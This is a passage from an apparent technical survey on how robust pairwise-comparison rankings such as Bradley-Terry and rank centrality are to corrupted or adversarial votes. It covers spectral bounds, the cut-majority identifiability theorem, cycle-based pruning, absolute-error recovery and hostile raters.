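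The overestimate can grow with the number of items. Suppose there are two groups of 50 items, with one vote on every pair inside each group and a single vote between the groups. The ordinary spectral gap is below 0.04, so the bound allows a change of more than 100 per flip, while the true maximum is 2. Han and colleagues note that the largest resistance in a graph of $n$ items lies between $1/(n\lambda)$ and $2/\lambda$, and that some graphs come close to each end of this range.

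Even the best design gives limited protection when there are many items. With votes spread evenly over all pairs, $\lambda=2N/(n-1)$, so flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the votes can move a score difference by up to $2\varepsilon(n-1)$. For 100 items and 0.5% of the votes, this limit is about 1, the difference between an even record and a unanimous one. An attacker can achieve at least half of it by flipping only votes that involve the two items, if there are enough of them.

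### Gaps and bottlenecks

A large ordinary gap rules out bottlenecks. For every split of the items into two groups, Cheeger's inequality gives

$$\frac{\text{votes between the groups}}{\text{items in the smaller group}}\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

To see why, give each of the $m$ items in the smaller group the number 1 and all others 0, then subtract the average so that the list sums to zero. The numerator in the definition of $\lambda$ becomes the number of votes between the groups, and the denominator becomes $m(n-m)/n$, which is at least $m/2$. Splitting the complete six-item graph into halves gives 36 votes for three items, or 12 per item, which is half of its $\lambda$ of 24. The bridge between the triangles has only 4 votes for three items.

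This limits attacks that move a whole group. To raise $m$ items by $t$ relative to all the others without changing any other difference, an attacker must shift the average margin of every pair between the groups by $t$. This requires flipping a fraction $t/2$ of the votes between the groups, which is at least $t\lambda m/4$ votes. When the gap is large, moving half the items together requires flipping far more votes than moving one.

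The inequality has a counterpart for the normalized gap. In this version, a group's size is the total number of votes its items took part in. Let $\Phi$ be the smallest ratio, over all splits into two groups, of the votes between the groups to the smaller group's total. It is at least $\mu/2$ and at most $\sqrt{2\mu}$, so a small normalized gap means that the graph has a bottleneck. For the two triangles, $\Phi$ is 4/28, or 0.14, and the limits are 0.10 and 0.64. Because of the square root, the limits are so far apart that the gap is a poor estimate of how narrow the bottleneck is.

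### One rarely compared item

Suppose a new item, G, joins the complete six-item graph and has been compared only once, with A. The ordinary gap falls from 24 to 1.13, and the bound on a single flip rises from 0.17 to 3.6. Yet the original six items are as safe as before, because no current between them passes through G and every resistance among them is still 1/12. Flipping the A–G vote moves G's score by 2 relative to all the others and leaves the differences among those six unchanged.

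The ordinary gap is small in every graph where some item has few comparisons. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, which studies ranking when somebody adds extra comparisons, that the ordinary gap is at most twice the smallest vote total of any item. A leaderboard that has just added a model with five votes therefore has an ordinary gap of at most 10, even if the other models share a million votes.

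The normalized gap handles G better. It falls only from 1.2 to 0.88, because it weights each item by its votes. Combined with the vote totals of the two items, it also gives a more specific bound on their resistance:

$$R(i,j)\le\frac{1}{\mu}\Big(\frac{1}{d_i}+\frac{1}{d_j}\Big).$$

For B and C this gives 0.114, close to the true value of 0.083, whereas $2/\lambda$ is 1.78. For A and G it gives 1.19, and the true value is 1. The normalized gap has a different weakness when some items receive many more votes than others.

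### Bounds on chance error

Shah and colleagues prove a general bound on the error that honest but random votes cause. Under the Bradley-Terry model and similar ones, the expected squared error of maximum likelihood, summed over all $n$ items, is at most a constant times

$$\frac{n}{\lambda' N},$$

where $N$ is the number of votes and $\lambda'$ is the gap of the Laplacian divided by $N$. The product $\lambda'N$ is the ordinary gap, so the bound is simply $n/\lambda$ times a constant that depends on the range of the scores. On a complete graph the total error is of order $n^2/N$, and no design improves on this order. For two fully compared halves joined by one pair, Shah and colleagues can only place the worst-case error between order $n^3/N$ and order $n^4/N$. In their simulations this design and a path had the largest errors, while the complete graph and the star had the smallest.

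The bound is often loose because it treats every item as if it were as hard to place as the worst-connected part of the graph. Shah and colleagues study a related model in which each comparison returns a noisy numerical difference instead of a vote. They show that the error in this model is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the non-zero eigenvalues, and they conjecture the same for votes. This sum equals the total of all the resistances divided by $n$, so it is closely related to the average resistance in the later result of Hendrickx and colleagues. When G joins the six items, $n/\lambda$ rises from 0.25 to 6.2. The sum of reciprocals rises from 0.21 to 1.10, and most of that increase comes from G's own uncertain score.

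The October 2026 bound of Han and colleagues uses both resistance and the gap. With high probability, and for all $i$ and $j$ at once, the error in the Bradley-Terry score difference between $i$ and $j$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{R(i,j)\log n}+\frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda}.$$

The theorem assumes that the range of the scores stays bounded and that $\lambda$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$ as items are added. It does not require a particular pattern of comparisons or balanced vote totals across items. The resistance term is the error that would remain if scores responded linearly to votes. The gap term covers the rest of the error, which arises because chance errors elsewhere in the graph change the conductances in the Bradley-Terry circuit. These changes can shift the scores of even two very well-connected items.

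Han and colleagues show with an example that a bound of this kind needs both terms. Two items never play each other, but each plays all $n-2$ other items $L$ times. The first has 2-to-1 odds against each opponent, and the second has 1-to-2 odds. The random error in the estimated difference between the two has a standard deviation of about $3/\sqrt{(n-2)L}$, which shrinks as opponents are added. Maximum likelihood also has a bias that overstates the difference by about $3/(4L)$, however many opponents there are. With 2,048 items and 50 votes per pair, the standard deviation is 0.009 and the bias is 0.015. The random error exceeds the bias only above about 200 votes per pair, and simulations closely matched this prediction.

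In many graphs the gap term overestimates the part of the error it is meant to cover. Han and colleagues simulated outcomes on the network of men's professional tennis matches from 1980 to 2024. For the nine pairs of players they examined, that part was 2% to 10% of $\sqrt{R}$, although the bound allowed it to be about as large as $\sqrt{R}$.

### Can honest comparisons do harm?

Researchers call an adversary who adds comparisons but falsifies none "semi-random", because the organiser first picks each possible pair with probability $p$ and the adversary then adds more pairs. The question is whether a lopsided set of additions can make an estimate worse.

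For a fixed set of items, adding votes never raises any resistance, a fact known as Rayleigh's monotonicity principle. It also never lowers the ordinary gap, because each added vote contributes a nonnegative term $(v_i-v_j)^2$ to the numerator in the definition of $\lambda$. Han and colleagues state the monotonicity principle in a form that also covers deletions. If every pair keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of its votes, resistances grow by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. An attacker who deletes up to half the votes on each pair can therefore at most double the resistances.

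The principle also suggests a simple remedy for the newcomer G, which is to compute the bound without it. Leaving G out removes wires, which can only raise the resistances among the remaining items, so the bound still holds for them. In this example, leaving G out also restores the gap to 24.

Extra votes can lower the normalized gap, because they also increase its denominator. Suppose honest voters raise the count inside the two triangles from 4 to 40 votes per pair, while the bridge stays at 4. The ordinary gap rises from 1.75 to 2.55, and the resistance between two items in the same triangle falls from 1/6 to 1/60, but the normalized gap drops from 0.20 to 0.03. Lee and colleagues illustrate that adding a single new pair can also reduce it. They cite a 2017 proof by Eldan, Rácz and Schramm that adding a random pair to a random graph shrinks its normalized gap with positive probability.

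A bottleneck in the comparison graph slows the random walk that rank centrality uses. Lee and colleagues prove that the method keeps the error bound it has under uniform sampling, of order $\sqrt{\log n/(npk)}$ with $k$ votes per pair, if no item's comparisons are too concentrated on a few opponents and the walk's spectral gap stays above a fixed constant. That gap depends on the normalized gap of the comparison graph, how unequal the vote totals are, and the range of the scores. Both conditions still hold when items are compared more often within groups than between them, provided that the difference in frequency is bounded and the graph is dense enough.

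Losing this guarantee does not necessarily make the ranking less accurate. In the two-triangle graph, the walker's long-run traffic from C to D must equal the traffic back. The ratio of C's share of the walker's time to D's is therefore C's wins over D divided by D's wins over C, and votes inside the triangles don't affect it. When extra votes there lower the normalized gap from 0.20 to 0.03, the comparison across the bridge stays exactly as accurate as before, and the scores inside each triangle become more reliable. Extra honest votes also cannot loosen Yang and Ma's 2026 bound for rank centrality, which suggests that much of the apparent harm comes from the method of proof.

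### Reweighting as a remedy

Yang and colleagues wanted to find the best $K$ items despite a semi-random adversary. They fit the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood but multiply each pair's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1. An algorithm chooses weights that approximately maximise the ordinary gap of the weighted graph, while keeping every item's total weight below $2np$. The algorithm uses only which pairs were compared, not who won, so the weights cannot favour particular outcomes.

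Good weights exist because giving weight 1 to the organiser's original random pairs and 0 to the added ones would work. The algorithm only has to find weights that do about as well, without identifying the original pairs, and its running time is nearly proportional to the number of pairs. With $L$ votes per pair, the largest error in any score is then of order $\sqrt{\log n/(npL)}$, the same rate as for purely random pairs. The number of votes needed to identify the top $K$ is within a factor of $(\log n)^2$ of the theoretical minimum.

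Lee and colleagues apply the same weights to rank centrality. Their error bound matches the uniform rate only if each item has at least about $\sqrt n$ comparisons among the original random pairs. For 10,000 items, that is about 100 comparisons per item, whereas the graph becomes connected at around 10. They have no proof for sparser graphs, but they do not claim that the method fails there.

Their simulations used 30 to 135 items in three equal groups. Each item in the first group was compared with every other item in the first and second groups, other comparisons were rare, and the first and third groups were never compared with each other. As the number of items grew, the unweighted walk's spectral gap shrank towards zero, while weighting kept it roughly constant and gave smaller errors. Their theorems do not cover this design, because some pairs had no chance of being compared. The simulation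 also compared two methods on the same data, so it does not show that the extra comparisons made rank centrality worse. In a second simulation, with uniformly random pairs, weighting increased the gap but did not improve accuracy.

Yang and colleagues left open whether maximum likelihood needs weights at all. They found one case where it does not: items in clusters, with more comparisons inside each cluster than between clusters. The 2026 theorem of Han and colleagues makes a much more general answer possible. The original random pairs alone have an ordinary gap of at least about $npL/2$, and by Rayleigh's principle the added pairs cannot lower it. Substituting this into the bound gives an error of order

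$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npL}}+\frac{(\log n)^2}{npL}$$

for ordinary, unweighted maximum likelihood. Once $npL$ exceeds $(\log n)^3$, which is also the order that Yang and colleagues require, the left-hand term dominates and the rate is the same as with weights. If the scores have a bounded range and the votes are honest, reweighting is therefore unnecessary for reaching this rate.

Extra comparisons can still mislead an organiser about how certain the results are. Han and colleagues simulated 8,192 items and raised the chance of comparison for 20 of them from 0.8% to 80%. The average error in the score differences among those 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference much less often. The intervals narrowed as the random error fell, but the bias from the rest of the graph remained. For items outside the 20, coverage stayed close to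 95%.

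## How many corrupted pairs make the true scores unrecoverable

Under least squares, a corrupted pair moves the scores in proportion to its leverage, even when every other pair contradicts it. A better method might detect the corrupted pair and ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out when such a method is possible. They let the number of votes on each pair grow without limit, so that an uncorrupted pair shows the exact Bradley-Terry win probability. As before, the adversary may change, delete or add whole pairs.

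In this limit, an honest pair gives the exact difference between its two scores, which is the logarithm of the odds. A list of scores agrees with a pair if it predicts the pair's win share exactly. The true scores agree with every honest pair, but the organiser doesn't know which pairs are honest.

### Shifting one side of a cut

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the basic attack with five items and seven compared pairs. Each item's weight is the exponential of its score, so item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. The weights below are in units of 1/70.

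| Item | True weight | False weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 21 | 12 |

The attacker wants to promote items 1 and 2, so the false list doubles their weights and multiplies the others by 4/7, which raises 1 and 2 by a factor of 3.5 relative to the rest. Three pairs join the two groups: 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. The attacker raises item 1's win share against 3 and against 4 from 1/3 to 7/11, and item 2's win share against 4 from 1/2 to 7/9. The other four pairs need no change because each lies inside a group, where the weight ratios are the same in both lists. All seven pairs now fit the false weights exactly. Item 1 has moved from last to second, and item 5 from first to third.

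The same attack works on any cut. The attacker adds a constant to every score on one side and alters the pairs that cross the cut to match. The first section's attack on the bridge between two groups is the smallest case.

The attacker can succeed by altering only two of the three crossing pairs. If the attacker leaves 2–4 unaltered, the true weights agree with five of the seven pairs and the false weights agree with six, so an organiser who picks the weights that agree with the most pairs picks the false ones.

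### The cut-majority theorem

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes per pair, the true scores are identifiable if and only if every cut contains strictly more honest pairs than corrupted ones. These are cuts of the graph the organiser receives, which includes any pairs the attacker added.

The condition is enough because the true scores agree with a majority of the pairs in every cut, while any wrong list of scores $t$ lacks a majority in at least one. To find such a cut, we can group the items by the difference between each item's score in $t$ and its true score. There are at least two groups, because otherwise $t$ would be the true scores plus a constant. In the cut between one group and all the other items, $t$ has the wrong gap for every pair, so it can agree only with corrupted pairs, which are a minority there.

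Conversely, suppose at least half the pairs crossing some cut are corrupted. The attacker can create a false list of scores by shifting every true score on one side of the cut by the same amount, then set the corrupted pairs to match it. Pairs that don't cross the cut agree with both lists. Among those that do, the honest pairs agree with the true list and the corrupted pairs with the false one. The organiser would receive exactly the same data if the false list were true and the honest crossing pairs had been corrupted instead. That would take no more corruption, so no algorithm can tell which list is true.

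This second half is a worst-case claim. When the condition fails, some choice of false results defeats every method, but an attacker who chooses carelessly may not succeed. Suppose three of A's five pairs in a complete six-item graph are corrupted, and each implies a different wrong score for A. The two uncorrupted pairs still agree on A's true score, so a rule that picks the scores consistent with the most pairs recovers the true scores.

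### Counting pairs in particular graphs

An attacker who can only change pairs must corrupt half the pairs in the smallest cut, rounded up, to make the true scores unrecoverable. In the complete graph on six items, separating one item cuts 5 pairs, separating two cuts 8, and separating three cuts 9. The smallest cut is 5, so corrupting three of a single item's pairs is enough to hide its true score, and corrupting two pairs is never enough.

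In the graph of two triangles joined by a bridge, corrupting any one pair is enough to make the true scores unrecoverable. For example, A is compared only with B and C. If the attacker falsifies A–B, the cut around A has one correct pair and one false pair, and the organiser can't tell which is which.

The rule for deletions and additions comes from the same count. If a cut starts with $C$ honest pairs and the attacker changes $c$ of them, deletes $d$ and adds $a$ false ones, then $C-c-d$ honest pairs face $c+a$ corrupted pairs. Recovery is guaranteed as long as

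$$2c+d+a<C$$

in every cut. Changing a pair counts double because it removes an honest pair and creates a corrupted one. An attacker who can only delete has to remove the whole cut.

A complete graph with many items protects the ranking as a whole far better than it protects any one item. A hundred items have 4,950 pairs. Corrupting 50 of them, about 1%, is enough to make one item's true score unrecoverable. Shifting the scores of half the items relative to the other half requires corrupting 1,250 of the 2,500 pairs between the halves, about a quarter of all pairs.

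Limiting how many of each item's pairs are corrupted doesn't always prevent such a split. Agarwal and colleagues point to dense groups joined by few pairs. Suppose there are two groups of 50 items, with every pair compared within each group and each item compared with one partner in the other group. Only 50 pairs connect the groups, so corrupting 25 of them leaves the groups' relative standing undetermined, even though no item has more than one corrupted pair out of its 50.

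### One quarter of each item's pairs

An Erdős–Rényi graph includes each possible pair independently with probability $p$. If $p$ is at least a large enough multiple of $\log n/n$, then with high probability every cut contains close to its expected number of pairs, which is $m(n-m)p$ for a cut separating $m$ items from the rest. Agarwal and colleagues use this to replace the condition on cuts with a limit on the fraction of each item's pairs that the attacker corrupts. The true scores are identifiable if that fraction is below a quarter for every item, but if the attacker may corrupt more than a quarter, some attack makes them unidentifiable.

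The threshold of $1/4$ comes from splitting the items in half. Each item has about $np$ pairs. If the attacker can corrupt a share $\gamma$ of each item's pairs, at most about $\gamma mnp$ corrupted pairs cross the cut between a group of $m$ items and the rest. When the group contains at most half of the items, at least about $mnp/2$ pairs cross the cut. The corrupted pairs are a minority of these if $\gamma mnp<mnp/4$, that is, if $\gamma<1/4$.

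An attacker who can corrupt more than a quarter of each item's pairs can make the true scores unrecoverable. The attacker splits the items into two random groups of equal size and, for each item in the first group, falsifies slightly more than half of its pairs with the second, chosen at random. Only about half of an item's pairs are with the other group, so this corrupts just over a quarter of all the item's pairs. Choosing the pairs at random also spreads the corruption evenly over the second group. Isolating a single item would take half of its pairs, so attacking many items at once needs a smaller share per item.

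Below the threshold, only the true scores agree with more than three quarters of every item's pairs, so an organiser can check a proposed set of scores in one pass through the data. Agreement with a bare majority of each item's pairs would not be enough, because false scores can agree with nearly three quarters.

A similar limit holds for any graph, with the normalized spectral gap $\mu$ in place of randomness. Here $\mu$ counts every pair once, regardless of its votes. For a group $S$, let $d(S)$ be the total number of pairs its items take part in, and take the side of the cut where this total is smaller. If at most a share $g$ of each item's pairs is corrupted, at most $g\,d(S)$ corrupted pairs cross the cut. By Cheeger's inequality, at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d(S)$ pairs cross it in all. The corrupted pairs are therefore a minority in every cut whenever

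$$g<\frac{\mu}{4}.$$

This is a short derivation, and nobody seems to have published it in this form.

For a large complete graph, $\mu$ is close to 1 and the limit is again a quarter. For the six-item complete graph, $\mu=1.2$ and the limit is 30%, so one corrupted pair per item is safe. That allows three corrupted pairs in total if no two share an item, although three on the same item would make the true scores unrecoverable. For the two triangles, $\mu$ is 0.20 and the limit is 5%. No item there has more than three pairs, so the limit correctly allows no corruption. For the two groups of 50 with one partner each, $\mu=0.04$ and the formula gives a limit of 1%, but the true limit is 2%. On other graphs the formula can be much too cautious, since Cheeger's inequality may greatly understate the smallest cut.

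### Random errors are easier to undo

The quarter applies to an attacker who coordinates the false results. Random errors do much less harm. *Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* (Chen and Goldsmith, 2014) studies items that can each take one of $M$ values. Each measurement of a pair is correct with probability $p$ and otherwise uniformly random. When $M$ is large, exact recovery on a random graph is possible once $p$ exceeds a threshold of order $\log n$ divided by the number of pairs per item. With many pairs per item, recovery is possible even when almost all measurements are wrong, because random false values rarely agree with one another and the few correct ones can still be identified.

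The shape of the graph also matters less in that setting. Chen and Goldsmith prove that the limit depends almost entirely on how many pairs each item has, if the smallest cut is not much smaller than the smallest number of pairs that any item has and some balance conditions hold. A random graph and a graph that joins only nearby points on a sphere give similar limits.

Errors agree with each other more often when there are only two possible values. *Decoding binary node labels from censored edge measurements* (Abbe, Bandeira and colleagues, 2014) considers items that belong to one of two communities. Each pair indicates whether its two items belong to the same community, and is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. On a random graph with $\varepsilon$ near one half, recovery takes about $2\log n/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ pairs per item, and an efficient algorithm needs at most twice as many. With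 10,000 items and 40% of the pairs wrong, that is roughly 460 pairs per item. An attacker who could choose which 40% to falsify would defeat every method on the same graph by flipping just over half of the pairs between two equal halves of the items.

### Finding the corrupted pairs from cycles

The theorem establishes when recovery is possible but doesn't give a practical way to do it, since even fifty items have about 560 trillion cuts. Agarwal and colleagues look at cycles instead. Around a cycle of uncorrupted pairs, the score differences add up to zero, or equivalently the odds $p_{uv}/p_{vu}$ multiply to 1. If they don't, at least one pair in the cycle is corrupted. A consistent cycle can still contain corrupted pairs, because an attacker can make several of them fit together.

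Their algorithm assigns each pair a suspicion $x$ between 0 and 1 by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which fast solvers exist. It makes the total suspicion as small as possible, subject to two rules:

- In every inconsistent cycle of at most $4+\log n/\log(np)$ pairs, the suspicions add up to at least 1.
- At each item, they add up to at most a share $\log(np)/(125\log n)$ of the item's pairs.

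The algorithm then deletes every pair whose suspicion is at least $\log(np)/(5\log n)$ and computes scores from the remaining pairs with a variant of rank centrality.

Some solution always exists if the corruption stays within the second rule, because giving 1 to corrupted pairs and 0 to honest ones satisfies both rules. The second rule also protects honest pairs, since dividing the two limits shows that the algorithm can delete at most 1/25 of any item's pairs. Agarwal and colleagues prove that in a random graph, whichever pairs the attacker corrupts and the algorithm deletes within these limits, the remaining honest pairs still link any two items by a path of at most $3+\log n/\log(np)$ steps.

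Now suppose a corrupted pair escaped deletion. Together with the honest path between its two items, it forms an inconsistent cycle short enough for the first rule to apply. But every pair in that cycle has a suspicion below the cutoff, so the total is less than

$$\Big(4+\frac{\log n}{\log(np)}\Big)\frac{\log(np)}{5\log n}=\frac45\cdot\frac{\log(np)}{\log n}+\frac15\le 1,$$

which breaks the first rule. No corrupted pair can escape, and with unlimited votes the algorithm recovers the scores exactly.

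Denser graphs tolerate more corruption because their cycles are shorter. The linear program may spread the required total of 1 evenly over a cycle, so the cutoff has to be below 1 divided by the cycle's length. With a long cycle, the cutoff must be so low that the algorithm would delete too many honest pairs unless the second rule is very strict.

Recovery is proven when at most a fraction $\log(np)/(125\log n)$ of each item's pairs are corrupted. This fraction never exceeds 1/125, or 0.8%, whereas recovery becomes impossible at 25%. An item therefore needs at least 125 pairs before the theorem allows one of them to be corrupted. With 10,000 items and 100 pairs each, the limit is 0.4% of 100 pairs, which is less than one pair, so the theorem doesn't cover any corruption.

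On a complete graph, the method in Lerman and Shi's *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing* (2019) has a better guarantee. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, the method works if, for every pair, at least three quarters of the short cycles through it contain no other corrupted pair. If a share $g$ of each item's pairs is corrupted, at most about $2g$ of the triangles through a given pair contain another corrupted pair, so the condition holds up to $g=1/8$. The condition fails on sparse random graphs, where Agarwal and colleagues improve on this result.

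With finitely many votes per pair, even cycles of uncorrupted pairs don't close exactly, so the algorithm allows some slack, which grows with the length of the cycle and with the ratio $b$ between the largest and smallest weights. With $n$ items and $L$ votes per pair, the error in the recovered weights is of order $\sqrt{\log n/L}$, the same rate as without an attacker. However, the slack is so large that for 100 items and $b=10$, even a triangle can't count as inconsistent until each pair has about 14,000 votes.

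### Tests on synthetic and real rankings

The experiments by Agarwal and colleagues go well beyond the conditions their theorem covers. In the synthetic experiment, 50 items get random weights and each pair is included with probability $2\log n/n$, so an item has fewer than eight pairs on average. The attacker picks a random half of the items and falsifies a share $2\gamma$ of each one's pairs with the other half, where $\gamma$ is the corruption rate. The false results match a list in which the chosen items hold only 2% of the total weight. If they really hold 50%, the false results make them look 49 times weaker against the others than they are. The experiment varies $\gamma$ from 5% to 25% in steps of 2.5 points, with 50 random trials at each rate. At the highest rate, half of the pairs between the two groups are false, which is the theoretical limit.

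One version of the test used exact win probabilities, and the other used about 1,560 votes per pair. In both, the pruning algorithm's error stayed flat as $\gamma$ rose, until at high rates the filter failed to remove a few corrupted pairs. The errors of maximum likelihood and the rank-centrality variant without pruning grew steadily from the lowest rate.

For their tests on real data, Agarwal and colleagues needed graphs without weak cuts, so they couldn't use the GIF and YouTube datasets from earlier studies. They used complete rankings of 16 kinds of sushi and of the 12 items in the Irish dataset, which give a result for every pair. They kept each pair with probability 0.3, which leaves about 4.5 pairs per item for sushi and 3.3 for Irish, and treated the scores computed from the clean data as true. This time the attacker added false pairs instead of changing honest ones. The pruning algorithm's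 scores stayed close to those it would have given without corruption, while the other two methods had significant errors even at low corruption rates.

In a second set of tests, the attacker drew a random list of false weights and added randomly placed pairs that fit it. The results were similar and are encouraging for graphs this small, but in both designs the attacker ignored how the filter works, and the scores to be recovered on the real data were themselves estimates. An attacker who spread false pairs to keep suspicion low would be a harder test.

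### Minimizing absolute errors

There is a simpler way to recover the scores, and it works on every graph that meets the cut condition. Least squares penalises a large misfit so heavily that it prefers to spread the error over many pairs. Minimizing the sum of absolute errors doesn't have this preference:

$$\min_s\sum_{\text{pairs}}|s_i-s_j-m_{ij}|.$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the difference observed on the pair, either the average margin or the logarithm of the odds, and every pair has equal weight.

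In the first section's all-pairs design, the attacker changed the C–D margin from 0.2 to −1. The honest scores miss that margin by 1.2 and fit all the others, so their absolute errors total 1.2. The least-squares scores miss C–D by 0.8 and eight other margins by 0.2 each, for a total of 2.4. The honest scores therefore have the smaller total absolute error, but the least-squares scores have the smaller total squared error, at 0.96 against 1.44.

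Osting, Darbon and Osher propose this method in *Statistical Ranking Using the ℓ1-Norm on Graphs* and show that it is a linear program. In one of their examples, four items form two inconsistent triangles that share a pair. Least squares leaves an error on all five pairs, while the absolute-error solution puts the whole error on the shared pair. They cite general conditions under which such solutions concentrate the error on few pairs, but don't check whether comparison graphs meet them.

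The cut condition is enough when the honest pairs contain no noise. Let $s$ be the true scores, $t$ any other list and $d_i=t_i-s_i$. Moving from $s$ to $t$ raises the error on an honest pair from 0 to $|d_i-d_j|$. On a corrupted pair, the error can fall by at most $|d_i-d_j|$. The total error therefore changes by at least

$$\sum_{\text{honest}}|d_i-d_j|-\sum_{\text{corrupted}}|d_i-d_j|.$$

Now split these sums by level. For any number $\theta$, separate the items with $d_i>\theta$ from the rest. A pair crosses this cut exactly when $\theta$ lies between $d_i$ and $d_j$, so $|d_i-d_j|$ is the length of the range of $\theta$ for which the pair crosses. If $h(\theta)$ honest and $c(\theta)$ corrupted pairs cross at level $\theta$, the difference of the sums equals

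$$\int_{\min d}^{\max d}\big(h(\theta)-c(\theta)\big)\,d\theta.$$

By the cut condition, $h(\theta)$ exceeds $c(\theta)$ at every level in the range, so the integral is positive unless all the $d_i$ are equal. The true scores are therefore the unique minimizer.

Neither Osting and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues state this result, which is derived above. It bears on whether an efficient algorithm exists for every graph that satisfies Agarwal and colleagues' condition, a question they left open. With unlimited votes, one does. The organiser takes the logarithm of the odds on each pair, drops any pair with infinite odds (which must be corrupted) and solves one linear program. On a large complete graph or a dense random one, this works up to the full quarter.

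When half the pairs crossing a cut are corrupted, more than one set of scores can give the smallest total error. Osting and colleagues give the example of a single cycle in which each item beats the next by 1. Equal scores for all the items minimize the total error, but so do scores that put all the error on any one pair. Each item is in only two pairs, so we can't tell from the data which pair is wrong.

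Computer vision researchers use the same idea to locate cameras from the directions between them. *ShapeFit* (Hand, Lee and Voroninski, 2015) minimizes unsquared errors and provably recovers the locations exactly when an attacker corrupts a small share of the directions at each camera. In three dimensions, the share allowed shrinks as the number of cameras grows. It is constant only for points in a space of many dimensions, and even there the paper's explicit condition allows less than one in 1.5 million. According to *Cycle-Sync* (2025), the only other guarantee of this kind for camera locations is for a similar method. Scores on a line are much easier to handle, because the argument by levels reduces the problem to counting pairs in cuts.

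### What noise changes

With finitely many votes, no list of scores fits the honest pairs exactly, and the size of the honest majority starts to matter. Suppose honest pairs outnumber corrupted ones by at least $M$ in every cut. Repeating the argument with noise on the honest pairs shows that the absolute-error solution gets no score difference wrong by more than

$$\frac{2}{M}\sum_{\text{honest}}|\text{noise}|.$$

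In the six-item complete graph with C–D corrupted, $M$ is 3 because C's other four pairs are honest. If each of the 14 honest margins is off by 0.01, the bound is about 0.09. This bound is pessimistic because it covers the case where all the honest errors push the same way. Unlike the error that corruption causes in least squares, though, it doesn't depend on the size of the false margin.

The method also has to use the average vote for each pair, as Osting and colleagues do, rather than single votes. If C beats D 60–40, the number with the smallest total absolute distance to the 100 votes of +1 and −1 is +1, the same as for a unanimous record.

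*Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) handles crowdsourced comparisons that contain both ordinary noise and outliers. Its penalty is quadratic for errors smaller than a cutoff $\lambda$ and grows only linearly beyond it. The paper shows that this is equivalent to giving every comparison its own correction term, with a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. It also shows that the method reliably detects outliers on random graphs if the outliers are large enough compared with the noise. The method treats false results that are off by less than $\lambda$ as ordinary noise, so an attacker could corrupt every pair that crosses a cut and shift one side by a little less than $\lambda$ without triggering a correction.

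A ranking may also be accurate despite corruption even if the true scores are not recovered exactly. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that ordinary maximum likelihood stays accurate when a small number of comparisons are arbitrarily wrong. This is weaker than the cut theorem's aim of exact recovery, because the corrupted comparisons still affect the estimate.

### Corrupted raters instead of corrupted pairs

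The cut theorem assumes that most pairs have no corrupted comparisons. Datar and colleagues study hostile raters who are assigned at random, so the attacker can't concentrate on one cut, but every pair may have some corrupted comparisons.

If the organiser sees only each pair's win share, no comparison graph protects the ranking against such raters. Suppose they cast a share $f$ of the votes on every pair and want to raise one group of items against the rest. Take a crossing pair that the group's item honestly loses with probability $q$. By always voting for that item, hostile raters can bring its losing share down to $(1-f)q$. Adding $a$ to the group's scores lowers the losing probability by a factor of at most $e^{a}$. The hostile raters can therefore imitate the new scores on every crossing pair as long as

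$$a\le\log\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

The possible shift is 0.22 if 20% of raters are hostile and 0.41 if a third are, which is enough to turn a 60–40 advantage into a tie. The false win shares are perfectly consistent with one another, even if the organiser has compared every pair and collected unlimited votes.

The organiser can do better by recording who cast each vote. Datar and colleagues have the same raters compare an item with all of its opponents, or with a block of them in a faster version. For every way of dividing those opponents into two sets, the algorithm adds up each rater's votes for the item against the first set and subtracts the rater's votes for it against the second. Honest raters' totals cluster around the median. If too many raters have totals far from the median for some division, the algorithm discards those raters. Hostile raters who remain must have totals close to the honest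 ones, which limits the damage they can do.

The theory guarantees much less at realistic sizes than its tolerance of just under half suggests. The bound on the relative error is at least 480 times $\sqrt{\log\log n/\log n}$, which exceeds 200 for a million items, and an error of around 1 already makes the weights useless. Datar and colleagues calculate that, with the proof's thresholds, the filter would remove nothing until there were more than $10^{21}$ items. They chose tighter thresholds by hand for their experiments.

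With those thresholds, the filter's error in simulations was about half that of plain rank centrality even under the most damaging strategy, in which all hostile raters voted according to one random order. On rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, the filter also had lower errors than plain rank centrality for most strategies and shares of hostile raters. The order itself improved only slightly, partly because five of the ten kinds had similar weights.

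How the two theories compare depends on what counts as a corrupted pair. If one hostile vote is enough, Datar and colleagues calculate that the guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues tolerates a hostile share of only about $\log\log n/(\log n)^2$ on sparse graphs. The other theory tolerates a share of nearly half, but only if the organiser controls who votes on what. In the first section's two-group design, hostile raters with 4% of all the votes could cast six of the ten votes on the bridge if they chose where to vote.

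## Which corruptions show up as inconsistency

Some false votes contradict the honest ones, so an organiser may notice corruption even when they cannot recover the true scores. The Hodge decomposition measures how much of a corruption shows up as contradiction and how much changes the scores undetected.

### Splitting the margins into three parts

Jiang and colleagues treat the margins as a flow on the comparison graph, with $m_{ij}$ flowing from i to j and $m_{ji}=-m_{ij}$. The size of a flow $X$ is $\sum w_{ij}X_{ij}^2$, the weighted sum of squares that least squares minimizes. Two flows $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal if $\sum w_{ij}X_{ij}Y_{ij}=0$, and the size of $X+Y$ is then the sum of their sizes.

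The gradient part consists of the fitted score differences, $g_{ij}=s_i-s_j$. Subtracting it from the margins leaves a remainder, $r_{ij}=m_{ij}-g_{ij}$. Because the scores solve $Ls=b$, the weighted remainders at every item cancel:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_{ij}=0.$$

The remainder therefore circulates, with no net weighted flow into or out of any item. It is orthogonal to every set of score differences, because $\sum w_{ij}r_{ij}(s_i-s_j)$ equals $\sum_i s_i\sum_j w_{ij}r_{ij}$, and the inner sum is zero for every item $i$.

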